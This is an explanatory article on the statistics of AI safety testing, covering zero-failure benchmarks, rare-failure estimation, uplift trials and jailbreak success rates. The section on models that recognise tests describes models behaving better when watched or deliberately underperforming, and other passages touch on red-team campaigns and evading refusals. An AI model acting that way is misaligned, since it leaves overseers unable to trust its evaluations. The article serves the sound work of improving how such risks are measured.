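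Kaur uses the formula to calculate how many prompts without a failure would reduce the odds by a chosen factor, again assuming that the safer model's harm rate is half the other's.

| Harm rate of the less safe model | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
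| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The factor by which a developer should aim to reduce the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model compared with delaying a safe one. If the release would be 100 times as bad and the odds start even, a clean result should reduce the odds by a factor of 100.

Beyond some point the required benchmark is too large for anyone to run. If N is the largest affordable number of prompts, τ the target likelihood ratio and r the safer model's harm rate as a share of the other's, the lowest harm rate a clean result can usefully address is about

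p_min ≈ −ln(τ) / [ N × (1 − r) ]

With N at 100,000 and both τ and r at 0.5, this comes to about 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, even a perfect score on 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for harms rarer than this and rely on other kinds of evidence. Halving the odds is a low standard, though, and for a hundredfold cut the limit rises to about 1 in 11,000.

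Kaur took only the number of prompts from each benchmark and assumed the harm rates, the ceiling of 100,000 and the comparison with a model half as harmful. Replacing the safer model with one that never fails would halve the limit. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the limit, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. The rate also depends on the grading, and counting borderline replies as failures may lift a category back above the limit. These uncertainties make the exact limit rough, but 520 prompts are still too few to test for a one-in-10,000 harm.

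Kaur also points out that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. When a 520-prompt test is used to distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails half as often, a run with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the safer model. The less safe model should produce about five failures, and the safer one between two and three. A single failure points toward the less safe model only when that model's failure rate is below about 1 in 375. A clean run is still stronger evidence than that failure if the rate is above about 1 in 750, but for rarer harms the failure is stronger evidence.

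### Bounding one model or comparing two

A test with enough prompts to put an upper bound on one model's failure rate can still have far too few to show that the model fails less often than another. If a model fails on none of 299 prompts, its developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Kaur calculates that the developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model in a one-sided test, or 4,700 in a two-sided one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench would have a 23% chance of detecting that fall.

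Suppose an old model fails on 3 of 300 prompts and its successor fails on none. The successor's failure rate is probably below 1%, but the p-value for the difference between the models is about 0.25. The difference would reach the usual 0.05 threshold only if the old model had failed at least six times. Showing that a model improves on the last one usually takes a much larger sample than showing that its failure rate is low.

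### What counts as a trial

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 gives an exact count but omits the number that matters most to users. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts held out of training and judged four of the responses more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

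But users receive responses, and Anthropic sampled five for every prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. According to the card, one of the four prompts produced the problem in about half of its samples, but this isn't enough to recover the rate. Even with the number of harmful responses, a reader would need to know how they were spread across prompts to calculate a proper confidence interval.

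What counts as one trial is harder to decide when a person does the testing. An expert trying to break a model's safeguards will usually adapt, dropping approaches that fail and pursuing ones that seem to be working. If the expert sends 100 messages without success, counting each message as a trial gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that a message succeeds. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is a single trial, because each message depends on the replies before it and all 100 share one person's knowledge and blind spots. After one unsuccessful campaign, the upper bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 95%. Ten unsuccessful campaigns, each started afresh by a different expert, would lower it to 26%.

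One campaign can nevertheless provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts, depending on how much more often it succeeds against an unsafe model than against an acceptable one. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign's success rates are instead 90% and 85%, even five failed attempts cut the odds by less than a factor of nine.

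To learn how often a testing campaign finds a dangerous ability that is present, a tester has to run the same kind of campaign against a model known to have that ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. A small trial would leave the rate uncertain, since nine successes in ten campaigns are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The measured rate may also be too high for the new model if that model recognises the test and hides what it can do.

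### What Kaur would have developers report

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which developers would fill in for each category of harm before using a result with no failures in a safety argument. The basic fields are the testing procedure, what counts as one trial, the exact number of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt and the upper confidence bound. Developers would also state how similar related prompts are and give a second bound that allows for this similarity. Other fields include the likelihood ratio, the smallest difference the developers had planned to detect and the strongest claim the test supports. For very rare harms, developers might have to declare that no feasible benchmark could provide reassurance.

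One field is for "observed power", which usually means power calculated after the fact, a practice CONSORT's companion document rejects. In Kaur's version, the developer avoids this problem by calculating power against a difference chosen in advance.

Kaur says that developers already have all the data the template needs. This is true of the basic fields, which Kaur found almost entirely missing from the nine documents in the review, but it is doubtful for the rest. Kaur concedes that it is hard to estimate how often a campaign would succeed against an acceptable model, and the prior odds are a matter of judgement. A rule could reasonably require the counts, the unit and the bound without requiring the whole template.

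### From a small bound to a million uses

If a model has no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, so the result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures in a million uses of the same kind. A tester would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the upper bound to one expected failure per million uses.

Multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate by the number of uses only works for uses that resemble the test. If every test prompt was a harmful request, and one real conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, a million conversations would include 1,000 of them, and the upper bound would be about three failures. Developers rarely publish the share of conversations that contain such requests, so readers usually can't make this adjustment.

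Even a very low failure rate produces failures when a model is widely used. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and responds harmfully to one in a million. It would produce one harmful response a day on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

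### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without running millions of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the fact that a model that refuses a request once may comply if asked often enough. It estimates each query's probability of producing the harmful output, so even a test with no failures shows which queries came closest to causing one. It then converts the ten highest probabilities to the scale −log(−log p). On this scale, the highest probability should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

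Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, they came that close 72% of the time, and their average error was about fiftyfold. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimates are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

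For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods. They left uncertainty estimates for the forecasts to later work. A developer who published such a forecast would need to include its error record, because the percentage alone would not show how reliable it is.

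Angell and colleagues measured how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely reply, but 74% got a harmful answer at least once when each request was tried 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of this increase could come from errors by the AI grader. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm.

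That experiment took more than three million replies per model, well above Kaur's ceiling, although to only 313 different requests. To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

estimated harm rate = average of [ h × (probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version) ]

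Replies sampled from an unsafe version of a model can be used to estimate how often the original gives harmful replies. Harmless replies count as 0, and a harmful reply that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth. With 500 samples, this method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 harmless replies from the original model would show only that its rate of harmful replies was probably below 0.6%.

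The estimates changed greatly with wording. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had a harm probability of about one in a million, but the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. Angell and colleagues could predict the worst case among rewordings they had set aside, but this was a fairly easy test. They split the rewordings at random, so the two groups mostly shared the same original questions.

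In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model to make the rare event more common. They have tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2, and chose events whose true probability they could check, such as the appearance of particular tokens (words or pieces of words). It is unknown whether the method works as well for harmful behaviour in a frontier model.

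Both methods need access to the model's weights, which outside testers seldom have. They can also underestimate the failure rate without warning, because the samples may entirely miss a kind of failure that the original model produces but the altered model rarely does. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier estimates of this type, including importance sampling, for offering no guarantee of accuracy. The rule of three does offer one, provided that the trials are independent and resemble real use.

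A tester who finds no failures of known kinds still doesn't know how likely a new kind is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure the tester hasn't yet seen. Earlier work on this problem relies on the kinds seen exactly once. If six kinds have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the classic Good-Turing estimate of this probability is 6/3,000, or 0.2%. The paper's bound remains valid however often the tester checks it, so a developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough.

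OpenAI has tried to make testing closer to real use by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a study of this method on GPT-5.4. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate went on to change by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The replays also estimated the rate more accurately than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 categories (73%), but with so few categories the 95% interval for that share runs from about 43% to 90%.

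AlgeriaTech News reports that the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of about ten, and that the method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour slightly rarer than that would occur about 5,000 times a day.

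## Do trials with human participants need the full medical rules?

A model that scores well on virology questions may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Researchers measure how much a model helps people by running uplift studies, in which some participants do a task with the model and others do it without. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, treats these studies as a separate kind of evaluation that compares the model with a "status quo", such as an internet search.

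Uplift trials use a design from medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and give everyone the same task, and graders mark the results without knowing who had help. Uplift is the difference or ratio between the groups' results. Since each observation is a person, CONSORT's reporting items apply almost word for word. The main difference from medical trials is that participants know whether they are using an AI model, so their expectations can affect how they perform.

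### Why the groups are small

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists about 16 studies with human participants, most of them randomised. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study with 110 participants, split evenly between two groups, has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 37% to 63%, but would usually miss a rise from 45% to 55%.

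Specialists' time is expensive, and studies of dangerous skills need vetted participants and secure premises. Participants also learn things that a developer would rather not spread. OpenAI gave this as one reason for limiting the size of its 2024 study.

A very small study can detect a large effect. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, with and without an AI agent. The benefit of using the agent was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show whether the benefit varied between fields.

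### OpenAI's 2024 study and its footnote

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. All participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the written answers. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students.

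OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences were statistically significant. It had tested five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50 combinations, the threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

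In response to the footnote, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argued that the results were far more worrying than OpenAI's summary suggested. With so many tests, some correction was reasonable, but a Bonferroni correction is very strict when the measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness do. With 25 people per group, an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.001, the gain would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI itself pointed out that missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm, and that common statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms.

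Medical researchers avoid most of this argument by naming a main outcome before they see the data. If OpenAI had named the experts' total accuracy, it could have tested that at the ordinary significance threshold and treated everything else as secondary. Choosing total accuracy afterwards because it gave the more striking result would have been no fairer than playing it down.

A confidence interval would also have helped. OpenAI released its data, but the text gives the average gains without an interval. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88, and its one-sided p-value was just under 0.05, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to +1.9. A smaller p-value would mean a narrower interval. A reader could conclude that GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat with written answers, but could not conclude that it made no difference. A forum post about the study was nevertheless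 titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*.

A reader also couldn't conclude that GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because only the experts used a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

### Anthropic's planning trial

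Few developers published anything similar. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found one such trial among seven developers, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group had only the internet, which Anthropic considers the most accessible alternative to AI. The other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards.

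Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4. It divided each model group's score by the control group's to get an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

The trial's description doesn't explain the "±" or give an interval for either ratio. The table shows rough 95% intervals for three possible meanings of the "±", calculated with Fieller's method, a standard one for the ratio of two averages.

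| If "±" means | Opus 4 (2.53 times) | Sonnet 4 (1.70 times) |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% interval | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| One standard deviation, with nine people per group | 1.8 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| One standard error | 1.0 upward, with no upper limit | 0.6 upward, with no upper limit |

Opus 4's score was below 2.8, but all three intervals extend well above that, so the trial couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic reached the same conclusion by judgement, calling the score too close to rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and released the model with them.

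The label matters more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without those safeguards. The interval stays below 2.8 only if the figures are standard deviations, and even then it would pass 2.8 with eight people per group instead of nine. Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was less capable, including expert testing. It also disclosed that the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably weaker than the released one.

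Another weakness of the ratio is that this trial could hardly have produced a result of 5, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Readers can spot the problem with the ratio from the underlying scores.

Anthropic has continued to run these trials. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of its later card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical errors with that model and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6.

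### Active Site's laboratory trial

A written plan is weak evidence of whether somebody could carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, using harmless materials on five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus.

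The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.759.

This result can be described as "no significant difference" but not as "no uplift", because the interval runs from a three-quarters reduction in novices' chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase. In absolute terms, the effect could be anywhere from a drop of about 10 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 7. If a regulator had decided to tolerate at most a doubling, much as the FDA once set limits for diabetes drugs, the trial could not have shown that the models were below that limit.

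The trial does support a different reassuring conclusion, that novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions seldom completed the core tasks. The 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. This low rate may matter more than the ratio for judging danger.

Hong and colleagues explain why the trial was less informative than planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, which called for about 75 people per group. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and they would have needed roughly 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Readers can see what went wrong because the paper states the assumptions behind the sample size, as CONSORT asks.

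Other results point towards a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the p-value was 0.025, but that comparison excludes 25 of the people who were randomly assigned, so the two groups may no longer be alike. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and they disclosed this.

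Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a larger effect for work done on computers. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 95% interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the ratio that would mean no uplift. The two studies don't contradict each other, since answering biology questions and handling cells are different skills. A system card that reported either ratio without describing the task would mislead its readers.

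### What uplift studies need beyond CONSORT

CONSORT was written with drugs and other medical treatments in mind, and a drug doesn't usually change halfway through a trial. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research institute RAND, addresses the testing of general-purpose AI (GPAI) more directly. It covers uplift studies and benchmarks, with suggestions for each stage from design to documentation. It is aimed partly at developers that have to evaluate their models under the EU's AI Act.

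*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with 33 guidelines. It keeps CONSORT's reporting standards, including effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals, and adds several items specific to AI.

One is the model's version, which Kelly and colleagues want researchers to fix for the whole trial and report with its prompts and settings. A specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a public model began refusing more requests during preparations for a study. Active Site deliberately gave participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. Its trial therefore tested access to the best models available over that summer, as the dates in the paper show.

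Participants' skill with AI can also affect the results. Somebody who has never used a chatbot may get little help from one in a two-day study and much more after six months of practice. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to screen for experience and analyse groups with different skill levels separately. Active Site gave all participants the same four hours of training before assigning them to two groups.

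Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI anyway. Patients in a drug trial can rarely get an experimental drug themselves, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Contamination usually makes the groups more alike, so it hides uplift and makes a model look safer. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

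Preregistration, or publishing the plan before collecting data, is routine in medicine, and the CONSORT checklist includes registration details. Kelly and colleagues also want researchers to record and justify every departure from the plan. Hong and colleagues disclosed that they had lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. Without the registered plan and that timing, readers might suspect that they lowered the mark to get the result they wanted.

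One of the 33 guidelines fits safety testing badly. Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could mislead a young field. To keep 80% power, a trial needs about 70% more participants at this threshold than at the usual 0.05. A developer that couldn't recruit them would miss real uplift more often. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that AI makes workers more productive, but for a test meant to warn of danger, avoiding missed dangers matters more than avoiding false alarms. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether following their guidelines improves research.

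### Cost, speed and models that go out of date

The Active Site trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. With the same average hours per person, the 500 people needed to detect a doubling would have spent about 74,000 hours. The time required is a strong argument against a minimum sample size, but not against reporting rules. If developers published group sizes, averages and standard deviations, other researchers could pool the results of several small trials of similar design.

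Suitable participants are also scarce, and researchers can't recruit terrorists. They use students or professionals instead, and these people may differ from attackers in motivation and patience. Recruiting more students would narrow the confidence interval, but the sample wouldn't represent attackers any better, so reports need to describe who took part as well as how many.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. One specialist said that model cards make it "very difficult to know what was actually done", including whether participants had a day or a week. Developers have good reason to withhold a weapons study's tasks and grading criteria. But group sizes, time limits and confidence intervals would rarely help an attacker, and Active Site published all of them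 after its advisory board considered the risks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that system cards give the scores of people alone, AI alone and people with AI, along with the uplift ratio and confidence intervals.

The hardest objection to answer is that trials are slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, developers had released newer models. A developer can't delay every release for a trial that long, but it could run a short trial before release and a longer one afterwards, as drug companies do. It could also give outside researchers continued access to the version they are testing.

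Some trial results go out of date faster than others. If a trial finds that a model without safeguards gives novices substantial help, its more capable successors will probably help at least as much, so the warning still applies. But a better model or more practised users could overturn a finding of little or no uplift within months. Developers who cite an older trial as reassurance should therefore state which model it tested, when it was run, and the upper end of its confidence interval.

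## What do confidence intervals leave out?

A confidence interval covers only the error from testing a limited number of questions, conversations or people. Other errors can be much larger. If a test measures the wrong thing, a narrow interval makes readers more confident in a wrong number, which critics call false precision. This is the most serious objection to making intervals compulsory, and several recent results support it.

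### Random and systematic error

Random error makes a score come out too high in some samples and too low in others. Systematic error, or bias, pushes every sample in the same direction. Statisticians combine the two like this:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance shrinks as the number of observations grows, but the bias stays the same however large the sample is.

Suppose a model complies with 10% of plainly worded harmful requests and 40% of those disguised as something innocent, such as fiction. Half of the harmful requests from real users are disguised, so the model complies with 25% of them overall. The developer draws its test prompts from a pool in which only a third are disguised, so the measured rate is about 20%. The table shows the effect of adding more prompts from the same pool.

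| Prompts | 95% interval around a score of 20% | Typical error (root mean square) | Share of intervals that contain 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% to 28% | 6.4 points | About 76% |
| 400 | 16% to 24% | 5.4 points | About 29% |
| 1,600 | 18% to 22% | 5.1 points | About 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 19.2% to 20.8% | 5.0 points | Practically none |

If a developer's pool of test prompts differs from real use, a confidence interval based on 100 prompts is usually still wide enough to include the true value for real use. Increasing the sample to 10,000 prompts makes the estimate very precise for the pool but wrong for real use.

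If the developer publishes the two rates separately, a reader can easily correct this error by averaging 10% and 40%. Real test sets are harder to correct because they differ from real use in many ways at once, and the developer may not know what misusers will ask or how they will phrase it. Kaur cites work by Broomfield and colleagues on models that refuse a request in one form but comply when the same request is structured differently.

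### Two formats of one virology test

In its April 2025 report on the o3 model, OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test. It used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick all the correct answers. Reed and colleagues pointed out in their comparison of model reports that when SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

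An interval would have made the first result more misleading. Suppose the test had 322 questions, like the virology test in the GPT-6 Astra card, and the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5. The 95% interval for the gap on the easier format would run from about −5 to +5 points. OpenAI could have reported that interval correctly and concluded that o3 was at most slightly better than o1. On the recommended format, the gap is 9 points, with an interval from about 4 to 14 under the same assumptions.

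Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, meaning that better models no longer got higher scores on it. This can happen well below 100%, for instance if the answer key contains mistakes. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio's recommendation also came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it there.

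Differences in format can distort comparisons with people too. Google DeepMind gave intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the virology test, but left out human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues added those scores to Google DeepMind's chart and warned that Gemini had taken the test in an easier format than the experts had. Gemini's interval doesn't account for that advantage.

### One model in two harnesses

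A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model can access and retain, and what actions it can take. It is part of elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and effort testers use to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, confirms that figure but also reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% came from a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

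These two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort. Astra got 99.9% at the "high" setting and 62.7% at "max". With both at max, the scores are 98.6% and 62.7%, so the harness accounts for about 36 points. At low effort the gap is wider, with scores of 98.0% and 17.5%.

ARC Prize gives no interval for any of these scores. If 62.7% came from 100 independent games, the interval would run from about 53% to 72%, and more games would narrow it, moving its upper end further from 98.6%. Spending more on the same set-up wouldn't have revealed the problem either. At max effort, the standard harness already cost more than the other one ($26,098 compared with $17,332).

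OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI set it to retain its reasoning and condense conversations. OpenAI uses both settings in its products, so the official harness tested a weaker system than the one customers use.

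ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels. It uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and the other to measure how well a model does with its developer's own features. The higher score is usually more relevant to a decision about dangerous skills, because someone misusing a model can use those features too.

OpenAI had good reason to look for a harness that raised the score on ARC-AGI-3, which is not a safety test. A developer testing for dangerous skills has less reason to look for one, because a low score means fewer restrictions on the model.

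### Tests that are too easy or too familiar

If a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test can't show how much more the model could do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one and said it would need more hard tasks. Running the same 38 tasks again would have made the score more precise without revealing the limit.

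METR had faced the same problem in March 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The wide interval is a useful warning, but the words "at least" are just as important, because METR was reaching the limits of its method.

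Leaked questions are another source of bias. A model's training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers. If the model has memorised half the answers and can solve 40% of the other questions, it will score 70%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval would run from about 67% to 73%, far above the model's 40% success rate on new questions.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since models may have read about these flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws discovered in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so having read about the older ones may not explain the whole drop. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have memorised.

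Leaked test items can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. Leaked answers to a test of dangerous knowledge exaggerate the danger, which may lead to unnecessary restrictions. Leaked prompts from a refusal test are a bigger worry, because a model can learn to refuse those particular requests and still comply with similar ones.

### Models that recognise a test

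A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous skills. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) is low, but lists both possibilities among the limitations of that argument. It acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes and may be better at acting covertly.

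Suppose a model recognises a share q of its test conversations and behaves perfectly in those. Then

observed harm rate = (1 − q) × true harm rate

If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, a true harm rate of 10% shows up as 1%. With no failures in 1,000 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the harm rate, but a reader who thinks the model recognised 90% of the conversations as tests should raise that bound to 3%. If the model recognises every test, even a million clean conversations put no upper limit on how often it misbehaves outside testing.

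Nobody can calculate q from the test results alone. Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. More realistic tests help, though nobody can be sure they are realistic enough.

Training can produce a similar bias even if the model doesn't recognise the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training has just taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks the developer reports. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a confidence interval around a benchmark score can't make up for that.

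### When attack success rates are not comparable

An attack success rate is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge (a person or a program) counts as successful. Developers and researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the rates often don't support such conclusions.

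They compare a new jailbreak that succeeded 65% of the time with an older one that succeeded 40% of the time. The new one succeeded more often in this experiment, but inferring that it would also do so on other prompts requires at least a significance test. Whether it is the better jailbreak depends on what "better" means. A drug trial with survival rates of 65% and 40% raises the same issues, since a drug can prolong lives and still be too expensive or have terrible side effects.

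Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the rates have to estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Doctors would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, even in a very large trial. Comparisons like this are common in jailbreak research.

The number of attempts shows how easily it happens. Suppose one team tries each harmful prompt once and another tries each prompt twice, counting the prompt as a success if either attempt works. If the jailbreak works 40% of the time and the attempts are independent, the second team will report

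1 − (1 − 0.40)² = 64%

One extra attempt can produce almost the whole gap between 40% and 65%. With thousands of prompts, both teams would have narrow intervals and the difference would be highly statistically significant, even though they used the same jailbreak.

The same number of attempts can raise one model's success rate far more than another's. Suppose one model always complies with 10% of prompts and never with the rest, while another complies with every prompt 10% of the time. Both have a success rate of 10% on a single attempt. After 50 attempts per prompt, the first will have complied at least once with 10% of the prompts, and the second with more than 99%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied a model's temperature on 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success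 rates of individual prompts became far more varied.

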